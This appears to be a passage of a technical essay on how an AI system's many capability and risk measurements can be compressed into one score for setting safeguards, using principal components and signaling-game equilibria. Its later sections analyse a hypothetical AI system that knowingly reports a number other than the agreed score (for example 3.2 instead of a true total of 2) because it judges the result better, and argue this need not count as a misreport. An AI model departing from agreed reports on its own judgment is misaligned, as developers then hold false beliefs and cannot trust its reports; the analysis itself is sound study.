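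Let Δ be the distance between neighbouring arms of the spiral. No state is further than about Δ/2 from the curve, so without noise, reducing Δ can make the loss arbitrarily small, but never zero. Between two arms, the error is spread evenly over a width of Δ, so the average loss is Δ²/12.

Tighter arms make the curve longer, and that matters once there is noise. A curve that covers the unit square with arms Δ apart has a length of about 1/Δ. If the score runs from 0 to 1 along the whole curve, an error of σ in the score moves the developer's estimate by σ/Δ. For small errors, the total is roughly

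loss = Δ²/12 + σ²/Δ²

which is lowest when Δ² = σ√12, where the loss is σ/√3. With σ = 0.01, the best arms are about 0.19 apart and the loss is about 0.006. The exact average, with the same noise, still leaves more than 0.083.

The spiral does well because errors grow gradually with noise. As Floor and Ramstad explain, noise on a continuous curve moves the estimate along the arm, without the sudden jumps that interleaved digits allow. The jumps occur instead when the sender encodes the state, because two almost identical states on either side of the midline between two arms get positions a whole turn apart. A developer comparing two versions of a system could therefore see a large change in the score when the system had hardly changed, though the decoded safeguards would still be nearly right for both.

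The spiral is a good design but not the best one. For two independent measurements with bell-shaped distributions, *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) reports a numerically optimised, spiral-like curve that outperforms the spiral at every noise level tested.

### Why economists exclude such codes

Economists met the same trick when they tried to measure how much communication a market saves. Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, asked how many numbers the participants in an economy must exchange to confirm that an allocation of goods is efficient. They found that prices do this with the fewest numbers possible, at least in the standard textbook economy. If participants could combine several numbers into one by interleaving their digits, one number would always be enough and the comparison would be meaningless. Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, calls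 this "smuggling" many numbers into one.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, point out that the original results rule out encoding several numbers in one by requiring a form of continuity. The choice of restriction matters. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, shows that Mount and Reiter's conclusion holds under some definitions of informational efficiency but not others.

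Continuity alone isn't enough to rule out full disclosure through a single number, because Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve in 1890 that passes through every point of the square. This doesn't contradict the circle argument, because the curve visits some points more than once, and for those points the system has to pick one of several positions to report. The developer can still decode the state exactly from the reported position, and small errors in the score cause only small errors in the decoded state. Marschak concludes that excluding Peano's curve requires a stronger condition, such as differentiability.

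The curve's weakness is how much it magnifies errors. It sends each ninth of the line to a square with sides of 1/3, each eighty-first to a square with sides of 1/9, and so on. To learn the state three times as precisely, the developer needs a score nine times as precise.

Nisan and Segal's measure of communication requires a code to be robust, meaning that an error in the transmitted numbers changes the message's meaning by at most some fixed multiple of that error. They define the distance between two messages as the distance between the states in which people would send them. They show that a robust code needs at least as many real numbers as the messages have dimensions, which is two for a developer who must set two independent safeguards exactly. Peano's curve is not robust, because the multiple grows without limit as the errors get smaller. Any single spiral is robust, with a multiple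 equal to its length, but a spiral is never exact, and the length needed grows without limit as the remaining loss approaches zero.

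## How much a weighted score loses

People who want one number out of several usually add them up, giving some more weight than others. The result is a *linear score*:

s = c1θ1 + c2θ2 + ... + cnθn

The coefficients c1, ..., cn in the reporting formula are separate from the priorities w1, ..., wn. When the quantities vary independently over continuous ranges and each needs its own safeguard, no linear score can match full disclosure, though some come close. Others waste most of the system's information.

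### The loss formula

Suppose the state is Gaussian, meaning that each quantity, and every weighted sum of the quantities, follows a bell curve. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a table with each quantity's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. To keep the formulas short, let every quantity average zero, so that θ1 = 2 means two units above what the developer expected.

With a Gaussian state, the developer's best estimate of each quantity is proportional to the score:

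E[θi | s] = s × Cov(θi, s) / Var(s)

Let ri be the correlation between θi and the score. The estimate accounts for a share ri² of the variance of θi, and the rest remains. Multiplying what remains by the priorities and adding up the dimensions gives

loss = w1 Var(θ1)(1 − r1²) + ... + wn Var(θn)(1 − rn²)

The same formula is more compact in matrix form. Let c be the column of coefficients, c′ the same numbers written as a row, and W a table with the priorities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

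loss = tr(WΣ) − (c′ΣWΣc) / (c′Σc)

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so tr(WΣ) is the total variance weighted by priorities, which is the loss when the system reports nothing. The fraction is the loss that the score removes. Its numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between the score and each quantity, each multiplied by that quantity's priority. Its denominator is the variance of the score. A score therefore removes a lot of loss if it moves closely with the quantities that matter, and less if it also varies for other reasons. Doubling all the coefficients multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the loss stays the same.

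*Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) shows that, for any report, the state's covariance is the sum of the covariance of the receiver's estimate and the covariance of the remaining error, because the estimate and the error are uncorrelated. The derivation also uses the fact that the best estimate is a fixed multiple of the score, which requires the Gaussian assumption.

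Without that assumption, the formula can be badly wrong. In the four-state case, where each quantity is either 2 or 8, it gives a loss of 9 for the score 2θ1 + θ2, although the true loss is zero because that score reveals the whole state. That figure is the loss for a developer who insists on a proportional reading. Lipnowski and Ravid build that restriction into their model, so their results don't need a Gaussian state. They note that a receiver free to respond in any way would still choose a proportional reading if the state had a Gaussian or other elliptical distribution.

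When the state is Gaussian, a linear score leaves the same amount of uncertainty about it whatever the score's value, whereas in the four-state case the remaining uncertainty depends on the total.

### Priorities of four to one

Suppose θ1 and θ2 are independent, each with variance 1, and an error in the cyber safeguard matters four times as much as an error in the other safeguard, so w1 = 4 and w2 = 1.

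| What the system reports | Share of θ1's variance removed | Share of θ2's variance removed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| θ2 only | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| θ1 + θ2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 2θ1 + θ2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1.6 |
| 4θ1 + θ2 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 1.18 |
| θ1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both quantities | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each single score in the table, the two shares add up to 1. Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of this: the more a score reveals about one of several unrelated quantities, the less it can reveal about the others. Since the total is fixed, the developer does best when all of it goes to the highest-priority quantity.

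The score 4θ1 + θ2 gives each quantity a coefficient equal to its priority and does much better than the plain sum. Surprisingly, it still does slightly worse than leaving θ2 out. Including θ2 gives the developer a little information about the less important quantity but makes the score less informative about the more important one, where each unit of variance counts four times as much.

A small departure from the best score barely increases the loss, though, so a developer who has the coefficients roughly right gains little by refining them. The loss from the score θ1 + eθ2 is 1 + 3e²/(1 + e²), so setting e = 0.1 raises it only from 1 to 1.03.

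The more unequal the priorities are, the worse a plain sum does compared with reporting only the more important quantity. With two independent quantities of equal variance, the sum leaves half of the original loss whatever the priorities are. Reporting only the more important quantity leaves a fifth when the priorities are 4 and 1, and a fiftieth when they are 98 and 2, as in one of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples.

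### The best coefficients

When the quantities are correlated, reporting only the most important one is usually not the best choice. To find the best linear score in general, we first multiply each quantity by the square root of its priority, so that every squared error has weight 1. The covariance matrix of the rescaled quantities, M, has entries √(wi wj) × Cov(θi, θj), and its diagonal adds up to tr(WΣ), the loss with no report.

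Any such matrix has *eigenvectors*, directions that the matrix stretches without turning. It stretches each one by a factor called its *eigenvalue*. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors define n uncorrelated weighted sums, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the corresponding sum. The eigenvalues, written λ1, ..., λn from largest to smallest, also add up to tr(WΣ).

Every linear score is a mixture of these uncorrelated sums. If the jth sum enters with coefficient bj, the loss that the score removes is

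(b1²λ1² + ... + bn²λn²) / (b1²λ1 + ... + bn²λn)

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights bj²λj. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no linear score removes more than λ1 of the loss. A score that uses the leading eigenvector alone removes exactly λ1, leaving a loss of λ2 + ... + λn. To write this score in the original units, we multiply each entry of the leading eigenvector by the square root of that quantity's priority. In the four-to-one example, M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the best score is θ1, and the loss is 1.

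The same average can't fall below the smallest eigenvalue, λn, so even the worst linear score removes λn. In the example, the worst score is θ2, with a loss of 4. The best and worst scores both matter if the system can depart from the formula, because Bizzotto and Hancart find that they are the only linear scores that are equilibria when states are normally distributed.

The priorities don't have to act separately. A cyber safeguard that is too loose may be worse when the system also acts without approval, in which case two errors in the same direction cost more than two that partly offset each other. We can write this by putting entries off the diagonal of W. For instance, Lipnowski and Ravid describe a manager of two products who minds the size of the total budget more than how it is divided, with a loss of

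3e1² + 3e2² + 2e1e2

where e1 and e2 are the errors in the two budgets. If the right budgets are independent with unit variance, the eigenvalues are 4 and 2. The leading eigenvector is the plain sum, which leaves a loss of 2, while reporting either budget alone leaves 3. So a total can be the best single number even for unrelated quantities, provided that the errors compound.

### Principal components and further scores

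Statisticians call this calculation *principal component analysis*, a standard way to compress data with many columns into a few. The tutorial *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (2019) traces it to Karl Pearson's work in 1901 and describes its two equivalent aims, which are to find the weighted sum that varies most across the data and to find the one from which the original data can be rebuilt with the smallest squared error. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) shows that the error remaining after K such sums is the sum of the leftover eigenvalues.

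A developer's best linear score is the first principal component of the quantities after they are rescaled by the developer's priorities. The rescaling can change which score is best. Suppose θ2 has a variance of 3 in the example, instead of 1, while θ1 still has a variance of 1. The loss with no report is then 4 + 3 = 7. Principal component analysis of the raw quantities selects θ2, which leaves a loss of 4, while the rescaled version selects θ1, which leaves a loss of 3. An analysis of ordinary test results gives the score that best describes how AI systems differ, but the developer may need a different score to set safeguards.

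If the largest eigenvalues are equal, the corresponding directions are equally good. This explains why θ1 and the exact average did equally well on the unit square, with a loss of 0.083 each. (The square isn't Gaussian, but its symmetry makes the proportional reading correct for both of these scores.)

The result extends to reports with several numbers. A theorem in *From explained variance of correlated components to PCA without orthogonality constraints* (2024) implies that k linear scores together remove at most λ1 + ... + λk, and that they reach this limit exactly when they span the k leading directions. Only their span matters. For example, reporting the sum and difference of two quantities is as good as reporting the quantities themselves, because the developer can recover the quantities from them.

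Each additional score is therefore worth no more than the one before. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a receiver for whom each score takes a fixed amount of time or attention. When the most useful scores come first, the receiver should keep adding them until the next one is worth less than the time or attention it takes. With priorities of 4 and 1 and independent quantities, a developer who values that time or attention at 2 per score would ask only for θ1, and one who values it at 0.5 would ask for both quantities.

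Apart from that drawback, an extra score can't hurt a developer whose system shares its preferences. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, describe this as a general feature of teams, meaning decision-makers with the same objective. When objectives differ, more information can make some or all players worse off.

### What correlation saves

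Correlation makes a score more informative because a report about one quantity also gives information about the others. Suppose θ1 and θ2 in the four-to-one example have a correlation of ρ = 0.5.

| What the system reports | Loss at ρ = 0 | Loss at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| θ2 only | 4 | 3 |
| θ1 + θ2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| θ1 only | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4θ1 + θ2 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| The best linear score | 1 | 0.70 |

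The best score is now roughly θ1 + 0.15θ2, so the less important quantity now has a small weight. Even the worst row has improved, since a developer who hears only θ2 can make a better guess about θ1. Such guesses improve slowly at first as the correlation rises, because an exact report of one quantity removes a share ρ² of the other's variance, which is 25 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 81 percent at 0.9.

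A simple formula covers the case where n quantities have equal priorities, equal variances and the same correlation ρ with one another, where ρ is not negative. The best linear score is then the plain average. Its squared correlation with each quantity is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and subtracting this from 1 gives the share of the original loss that remains:

(n − 1)(1 − ρ)/n

| Number of quantities | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
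|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 16% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 98% | 49% | 19.6% | 4.9% |

As n grows, the share approaches 1 − ρ, so an average of fifty strongly correlated quantities is proportionally almost as good as an average of ten. But the total loss keeps growing because there are more safeguards to get wrong. With unit variances and ρ = 0.8, the loss is 1.8 for ten quantities and 9.8 for fifty.

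The developer doesn't need to know ρ to use the average, because the formula for the score is the same at every positive ρ, and the best response is always to set every safeguard to the reported average. Only the size of the remaining loss depends on ρ. *Information Design for Adaptive Organizations* (2025) has a similar result for public announcements within an organisation. When all the local conditions are equally correlated, the best announcement doesn't depend on how strong the correlation is, though it generally does with other patterns of correlation.

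Real quantities are more likely to form clusters, and then the average correlation can be misleading. For example, six quantities might fall into two groups of three, such as three skills and three risky tendencies, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and none between the groups. The average correlation over all pairs is then 0.32, the same as for six quantities that all have a correlation of 0.32 with one another. A single score leaves 57 percent of the loss in both cases. Adding a second score reduces the loss to 13 percent for the two groups, but only to 45 percent for the evenly correlated six.

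A developer deciding whether to ask for a second number should therefore look at the second eigenvalue, and not rely on a high average correlation instead. The correlations between real AI abilities have to be measured.

### When squares are the wrong measure

All these results depend on using squared error. Munif and colleagues caution that a different measure, such as absolute error, can change the receiver's best response. With a linear score and a Gaussian state, the best response to any symmetric penalty is still the conditional mean, but the choice of penalty can change how scores rank.

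Take two independent quantities with unit variance and equal priorities. Reporting θ1 leaves one quantity exactly known and the other completely unknown. Reporting the sum leaves both half known. Here is the expected loss when the penalty is the absolute error, its square or its fourth power:

| Penalty | θ1 only | θ1 + θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Squared error | 1 | 1 |
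| Fourth power of the error | 3 | 1.5 |

Under squared error the two reports tie. A milder penalty favours getting one safeguard exactly right, while a steeper one favours the sum, because the sum makes very large errors rarer. But the comparison uses a bell curve, where extreme states hardly ever occur, so it is weak grounds for preferring sums and averages out of concern about extreme harm. On a bell curve, a value more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs less than once in three million cases.

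Suppose instead that a system can be ordinary in nearly every respect and dangerous in one. Let there be ten risky tendencies, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and consider two systems:

- System A has all ten tendencies at 3.
- System B has nine at 2 and one at 9.

The average is 3 for A and 2.7 for B, so B looks safer when systems are ranked by average. But if serious harm comes from whichever tendency is highest, B is more dangerous. A developer who responds to B's average by setting all ten safeguards to 2.7 leaves the safeguard for the dangerous tendency too loose by 6.3. The danger is visible in the maximum, which is 3 for A and 9 for B.

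Squared error makes the average look better than it should here. With all the safeguards at 2.7, the loss for system B is 44.1. If the developer learns only the maximum and cautiously sets them all to 9, no safeguard is too loose, but nine are too tight by 7 and the loss is 441. The loss is ten times smaller with the average because squared error penalizes seven points of unnecessary restriction as heavily as seven points of exposure to harm. A developer who fears one catastrophic failure more than nine inconvenient restrictions would be better off with the maximum.

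The maximum also loses information. It is 9 for system B, but it would also be 9 for a system with all ten tendencies at 9, or for one with its single spike in a different tendency. A developer told only the maximum knows that at least one tendency is at 9, but not which one or how high the others are. The maximum also doesn't fall unless every tendency at that level does. If a system had all ten tendencies at 9 and its developer brought nine of them down to 2, the maximum would still be 9.

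The maximum also depends on how many tendencies the developer measures. If the tendencies vary independently around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten is about 4.5 on average, and the highest of fifty is about 5.2. Adding tests raises the score of a system that hasn't changed, so maxima from test suites of different sizes aren't comparable.

Whether the maximum or the average is better depends on the decision, even without unusual spikes. On the unit square, if the developer sets one overall safeguard to match the higher quantity, the maximum gives zero loss and the average gives a loss of 0.010. If the developer sets two separate safeguards under ordinary quadratic loss, the loss is 0.104 with the maximum and 0.083 with the average.

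Some scores fall between an average and a maximum. One takes the fourth power of each tendency, averages these, and then takes the fourth root. System A still scores 3, but the spike in system B now raises its score to 5.1, so B ranks as more dangerous. But a system with all ten tendencies at 5.1 would have the same score as B, even though it would need quite different safeguards.

A somewhat longer report avoids much of this. If the system gives the maximum, the name of the tendency it belongs to and the average of all ten, the developer can work out that B's other nine tendencies average 2. The developer then sets those nine safeguards to 2 and the remaining one to 9, which is correct. But if there were a second spike, with two tendencies at 9 and eight at 2, the developer would calculate an average of about 2.8 for the nine unnamed tendencies, and the safeguard for the second spike would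 be too loose by more than 6.

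## Why a system with the same goals may depart from the agreed score

The losses so far were calculated for a system that reports the score it and the developer agreed on. A system can depart from that score because its aims differ from the developer's, but it can also do so because it shares the developer's preferences, and the departure can leave both better off.

Because of such departures, very few scores can be equilibria. Bizzotto and Hancart described the possible equilibrium scores under quadratic loss as linear or discrete in 2025, and as linear scores and coarsenings of linear scores, meaning weighted sums rounded into grades, in their June 2026 revision. With a Gaussian state, only the best and the worst linear scores can be equilibria.

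### A better report than the true total

In the example with priorities of 4 and 1, θ1 and θ2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the developer and the system agree that the system will report the total, θ1 + θ2, the developer's best response is to set each safeguard to half the reported number, which gives an expected loss of 2.5.

Now suppose the state is (2, 0). The true total is 2, so an accurate report leads the developer to set safeguards of (1, 1), for a loss of 4 × 1² + 1² = 5. If the system reports 3.2 instead, the developer sets both safeguards to 1.6. The cyber safeguard is then off by 0.4 and the other by 1.6, so the loss is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. The developer is better off even though the system overstated the total by 60%.

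The same reasoning gives the best report in every state. Whatever number m the system sends, the developer sets both safeguards to m/2, so the system chooses m to minimise

4(m/2 − θ1)² + (m/2 − θ2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives m/2 = (4θ1 + θ2)/5, and therefore

m = (8θ1 + 2θ2)/5

The developer will use one setting for both safeguards. The best single setting is an average of the two quantities weighted by priority, but half the total is their unweighted average. The system corrects for this by changing the number it sends.

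If the system reports the total, the loss in a given state is 1.25(θ1 − θ2)². If it departs, the loss is 0.8(θ1 − θ2)². Departing therefore cuts the loss by 36 percent in every state except those where θ1 = θ2, when both losses are zero. Since (θ1 − θ2)² averages 2, the expected loss falls from 2.5 to 1.6.

This can happen even when the two sides want the same thing. A developer who could see the state (2, 0), but had to set the safeguards by the agreed rule, would also want the system to report 3.2. The agreement to report the total fails because, once the system knows the state, it can get a better result for both of them by reporting a different score.

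### Which weighted sums survive

We can test any other linear score in the same way. Suppose the developer responds to a report m by setting a1 = d1m and a2 = d2m. The system's best report is then

m = (w1d1θ1 + w2d2θ2) / (w1d1² + w2d2²)

The denominator only sets the scale. What matters is that the system gives the two quantities coefficients in the proportion w1d1 to w2d2.

If θ1 and θ2 are independent and have equal variances, the developer's best response to the agreed score c1θ1 + c2θ2 is to adjust the two safeguards in the ratio c1 to c2. The system then does best by sending a score whose coefficients are in the ratio w1c1 to w2c2. With priorities w1 = 4 and w2 = 1, this score puts four times as much weight on θ1, relative to θ2, as the agreed score did. The last column of this table assumes that the developer keeps reading the score in the agreed way.

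| Agreed score | Proportions in the system's best report | Loss if the system keeps to the score | Loss if it departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ2 | θ2 | 4 | 4 |
| θ1 + 4θ2 | θ1 + θ2 | 3.82 | 3.40 |
| θ1 + θ2 | 4θ1 + θ2 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| 4θ1 + θ2 | 16θ1 + θ2 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| θ1 | θ1 | 1 | 1 |

A system with the same goals would depart even from 4θ1 + θ2, the score that weights each quantity by its priority. It would keep to the agreed score only if that score had a zero coefficient, because zero multiplied by four is still zero.

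If the agreed score is θ1, the system has no reason to depart from it. The developer uses the report only for the cyber safeguard and leaves the other at its prior mean, so the most useful number to send is θ1 itself. The same reasoning applies to θ2, although it is the worst linear score available. The system can't use the report to convey θ1, because the developer would apply the number to the other safeguard. In the state (2, 0), for example, reporting 0 gives a loss of 16. Reporting 2 leaves the cyber error unchanged and makes the other safeguard wrong by 2, which raises the loss to 20.

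If the variances differ, the developer's reading of the score also depends on them, and the system's coefficients end up in the proportion w1Var(θ1)c1 to w2Var(θ2)c2. So the system keeps to an agreed weighted sum of independent Gaussian quantities only if every quantity in the sum has the same product of priority and variance. When all the products are equal, the system keeps to any weighted sum, and all of these sums are equally good. A developer who cares equally about two independent and equally variable quantities can therefore ask for their total and expect the system to report it.

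With more than two quantities, some equilibrium scores fall between the best and the worst. For three independent quantities with unit variance and priorities of 4, 2 and 1, reporting any one of them alone is an equilibrium, with a loss of 3, 5 or 6 respectively. Lipnowski and Ravid note that the equilibrium scores are the eigenvector scores, which in two dimensions are the best and the worst.

Correlation between θ1 and θ2 changes which scores are equilibria. In the four-to-one example with a correlation of 0.5, reporting θ1 alone is no longer an equilibrium. The developer now also uses the report to guess θ2, and sets the second safeguard to half the reported number. The system can improve that guess by including some of θ2 in the report. Its best report is (16θ1 + 2θ2)/17, which reduces the loss slightly, from 0.75 to 0.71. The two equilibrium scores are roughly θ1 + 0.15θ2, with a loss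 of 0.70, and θ1 − 1.65θ2, with a loss of 4.30. They are uncorrelated, so the developer can learn nothing about one from the other.

An agreed score that reports a single quantity can also fail when errors compound. Suppose the system and the developer share the loss from the two-product example, 3e1² + 3e2² + 2e1e2, and the quantities are independent with unit variance. If the developer asks only about skill at cyberattack and leaves the second safeguard at 0, the system's best report is θ1 + θ2/3. A system that is unusually prone to act without approval then overstates its skill, because a tighter cyber safeguard partly makes up for an autonomy safeguard that is too loose. Departing from the agreed score in this way reduces the loss from 3 to 2.67. In this example, the scores that the system has no reason to depart from are the total and the difference, with losses of 2 and 4.

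So a cooperative system may depart from the agreed score whether that score is a total or a single quantity. The developer has to know the priorities and covariances to tell which formula the system will keep to.

### Why the surviving scores are straight

No continuous formula for the score avoids this problem, even a more elaborate one that multiplies the quantities or gives extreme values extra weight. A short geometric argument shows this, assuming that the state can fall anywhere in the plane, as a Gaussian state can.

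If we measure each quantity in units that make its priority equal to 1, as in the calculation of the best coefficients, the loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The developer's reading rule determines which actions are available to the system, and the system always picks the one nearest to the true state.

As in a Voronoi language, a straight line halfway between any two of those actions separates the states closer to one from those closer to the other. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021) prove this in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions* for any number of dimensions and any distribution of states. Their result also covers a biased sender, whose bias shifts the dividing line.

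The states that share a best action therefore form a convex set, meaning one with no dents or holes.

Suppose some states score above s and others below it, and the states with score s cover no area. Since those states form a convex set, they must form a single point, a segment, a ray or a whole line. The formula is continuous, so any path from a state scoring below s to one scoring above s must pass through a state with score s. A path can go around a point, a segment or the end of a ray, but not around a whole line, so the states with score s must form a whole line.

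Two of these lines can't cross, because the state at the crossing would have two scores, so the lines must be parallel. Since the score is constant along each line, it is a weighted sum of the two quantities, perhaps with its values relabelled. With three quantities, the lines become planes and the same argument applies.

A system with the same goals may depart from a score even when the states that share each score lie on a straight line. The developer responds to each score with the average of the states on its line. That average is the nearest available action for every state on the line only if the developer's actions run at right angles to the lines. If the priorities are 4 and 1 and we rescale the quantities to account for them, the responses to θ1 alone or to θ2 alone meet this condition, but the responses to the total do not.

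If the states with score s do cover an area, the score amounts to a grade for that part of the plane. In equilibrium, a score is either exact everywhere or made up entirely of grades. Suppose the system reports θ1 exactly up to 1 and reports only "above 1" beyond that. The average of the states above 1 is 1.53, so the developer sets the safeguard at 1.53 after hearing "above 1". A system at 1.1 would get a safeguard that is wrong by 0.43, so it does better to report exactly 1, for an error of 0.1. The same problem arises at any border between an exact range and a grade.

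The borders between grades are also parallel. Near any point, a continuous formula takes values close to a single number, and a single number can border at most two grades, so three grades never meet at a point. It follows that no border ends inside the plane and no two borders cross. The grades therefore form parallel strips, which is a linear score rounded into grades.

### Grades that fail and quadrants that work

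The system still has an incentive to depart from the agreed score when the score is rounded into grades. Suppose the priorities are again 4 and 1, and the system reports only whether the total is high (above 0) or low (below 0). The developer responds to "high" by setting both safeguards to 0.56 and to "low" by setting both to −0.56. The system then minimizes the loss by reporting "high" whenever 4θ1 + θ2 is above 0. In the state (1, −2), for example, the total is −1, but "high" gives a loss of 7.3 and "low" a loss of 11.8. By reporting this way, the system gives the wrong grade in about 17 percent of cases and lowers the expected loss from 3.41 to 2.88.

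Badly placed cutoffs give the system a reason to depart from the agreed score even when there is only one quantity. Suppose θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the developer defines "low" as below −1, "medium" as between −1 and 1, and "high" as above 1. The average values of θ in these grades are about −1.53, 0 and 1.53. A system at 0.9 should report "medium" under these definitions, but the developer would then set the safeguard to 0, for a loss of 0.81. If the system reports "high", the loss is only 0.39. If the developer interprets the grades this way, any system above 0.76 will report "high", and any system below −0.76 will report "low".

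In equilibrium, each cutoff must lie halfway between the averages of the ranges on either side of it, which puts the cutoffs at about −0.61 and 0.61. The expected loss is then 0.19, compared with 0.26 if the system obeys cutoffs at −1 and 1. A developer who picks round numbers as thresholds should therefore expect some reports to cross them, and this alone isn't evidence that the system has different goals.

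When the quantities are independent, the quadrant report, which shows whether each quantity is above or below its midpoint, is an equilibrium whatever the priorities are. Each of the four possible reports leads to a pair of safeguards in the middle of its quadrant, so the system can't bring the safeguards closer to the true state by naming a different quadrant.

This report is discrete, so it fits the 2025 statement that equilibrium scores are linear or discrete. It isn't a coarsening of a linear score, because its cells meet at a point instead of lying in parallel strips. The narrower statement of June 2026 can therefore hold only if such a report doesn't count as a score. Continuity is a natural reason to exclude it. The developer can number the quadrants from 1 to 4, but no continuous formula rounds to those numbers, because four grades would have to meet at the centre.

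The distinction affects how much the developer loses. With two independent Gaussian quantities and equal priorities, the expected loss is 0.73 under the quadrant report and 1 under the best linear score. With priorities of 4 and 1, the linear score does better, and the loss under the quadrant report is 1.82. Bizzotto and Hancart's result is best understood as a limit on scores that aggregate the state by a formula. A developer who uses a list of named categories instead can sometimes do better, and the system will still have no reason to depart from that list.

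### If payoffs are shared, why isn't the best plan an equilibrium?

There is a simple argument that a problem like this shouldn't arise. Call a reporting rule and a reading rule together a plan, and take the plan with the lowest expected loss. If the system could reduce the loss by changing its reporting rule, or the developer by changing its reading rule, the new plan would beat the best one, which is impossible. So when payoffs are identical, the best plan is always an equilibrium, provided that a best plan exists. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) proves a similar result: common-interest games with noise have equilibria that are efficient ex ante, meaning as judged before the sender learns the state.

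Yet Bizzotto and Hancart find that commitment to a score can beat every equilibrium score. Both claims are true because they compare different sets of plans. The simple argument works only if the plan the system switches to was among those compared, and Bizzotto and Hancart compare only plans in which the report is a score. But the system chooses separately in each state and can send any number the developer would understand, so its choices need not form a score of the permitted kind. A plan outside the permitted set can therefore beat the best permitted plan, and the system moves towards the better plan as soon as it is free to choose.

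If only linear scores are permitted, the system can't gain by departing from the best one. When the developer's safeguards move in fixed proportion to the report, the system's best reply is another weighted sum, as the formula for m showed. If that reply improved on the best linear score, it would be part of a linear plan with a lower loss, which is a contradiction. The best linear score therefore needs no commitment. Lipnowski and Ravid credit Bizzotto and Hancart with essentially this result for two dimensions and shared losses, and extend it to more dimensions and to parties with different priorities.

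The argument also explains why the total fails. The total is linear, but it isn't the best linear score, so the system can do better by departing from it.

### A curved score that needs commitment

In the following example, a curved score beats every linear one, but the system would depart from it. The priorities are equal, and the two quantities are independent and Gaussian with unit variance. The loss is 2 with no report and 1 with the best linear score.

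The state can be plotted as a point on a map, with the average system at the centre. The system could report the state's bearing, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, instead of a weighted sum. A bearing of 0 means more skill than expected and average initiative, 90 means average skill and more initiative than expected, and 180 means less skill than expected. Because the bearing leaves out the state's distance from the centre, the developer sets the safeguards in the reported direction at the average distance, √(π/2), or about 1.25. The expected loss is 2 − π/2, or about 0.43, less than half that of the best linear score.

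The system has no reason to misreport the bearing, because the available actions form a circle around the centre and the point on the circle nearest to any state lies in that state's direction. This report is therefore an equilibrium, although it is neither linear nor discrete. The geometric argument doesn't apply to it because the bearing isn't continuous. Bearings of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but have very different scores. The states that share a bearing form a ray, and a path can get from one side of a ray to the other by going around its end.

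Suppose the developer insists on a continuous formula, so that a small change in the system never causes a large jump in its score. In one such formula, the score equals the bearing up to 350 degrees, then falls quickly back to 0 over the last ten. (The score also needs smoothing very close to the centre, where all the bearings meet, but this adds almost nothing to the loss.) Each score now corresponds to two bearings. A score of 175, for instance, can mean a bearing of 175 or 355. The second is much less common, because the score falls so quickly over the last ten degrees. A developer who takes both into account has an expected loss of about 0.51, still far better than 1, provided the system keeps to the formula.

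A system with the same goals as the developer won't voluntarily keep to the agreed formula. For a state at a bearing of 355 degrees and a distance of 2 from the centre, the formula prescribes a score of 175. The developer then responds with safeguards in almost exactly the wrong direction, for a loss of about 10. If the system reports 350 or 0 instead, the safeguards are only five degrees off and the loss is about 0.6. Because the system shares the developer's preferences, it will prefer one of these reports. But once it stops using the return path between 350 and 0, two neighbouring directions near 355 degrees get scores at opposite ends of the scale, and the report no longer follows a continuous formula.

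The two sides thus have three options to compare:

| Report | Expected loss | Does the system keep to it without commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| The best linear score | 1 | Yes |
| The continuous version of the bearing | 0.51 | No |
| The bearing itself | 0.43 | Yes |

If the score must be continuous, commitment cuts the loss roughly in half. If the score can jump, the loss is smaller still, even without commitment. Commitment therefore helps here only because the score must be continuous. Requiring continuity can still be reasonable, since a developer comparing two versions of a system doesn't want an insignificant change to move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

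Announcing a formula for the score doesn't commit the system to using it. Kazıklı and colleagues treat the equilibrium without commitment as the appropriate model when one party can't see the other's rule or doesn't trust an announcement of it. A line in a specification that defines the score is only an announcement if the system still chooses the number. The developer has commitment if separate software calculates the score from measurements the system can't alter, or if the system treats the agreed formula as binding even when another number would lead to a better outcome.

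Commitment can also do harm. In the four-to-one example, holding the system to the total would keep the expected loss at 2.5, while a free system would reduce it to 1.6. A developer should know that a formula is good before enforcing it. If the best linear score is good enough, asking for that score is simpler, since the system will report it without enforcement.

### What counts as a misreport

In the state (2, 0), the system reports a total of 3.2 although the true total is 2. The report is false as a statement about the total, but it is the best advice the system can give on where to set the safeguards. Whether it counts as a misreport depends on what the developer takes the number to mean and what else the developer uses it for.

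If the developer knows that the system weights the quantities four to one, nobody is misled, because the developer reads the number as (8θ1 + 2θ2)/5 and "total" is only an inaccurate label. In any equilibrium, the developer interprets the report by the rule the system follows, so the report can't be systematically misleading. But a developer who knew the real rule would change its reading of the number, and the system might then change its report again. Until the system's rule and the developer's reading fit each other, the developer holds a false belief about the total.

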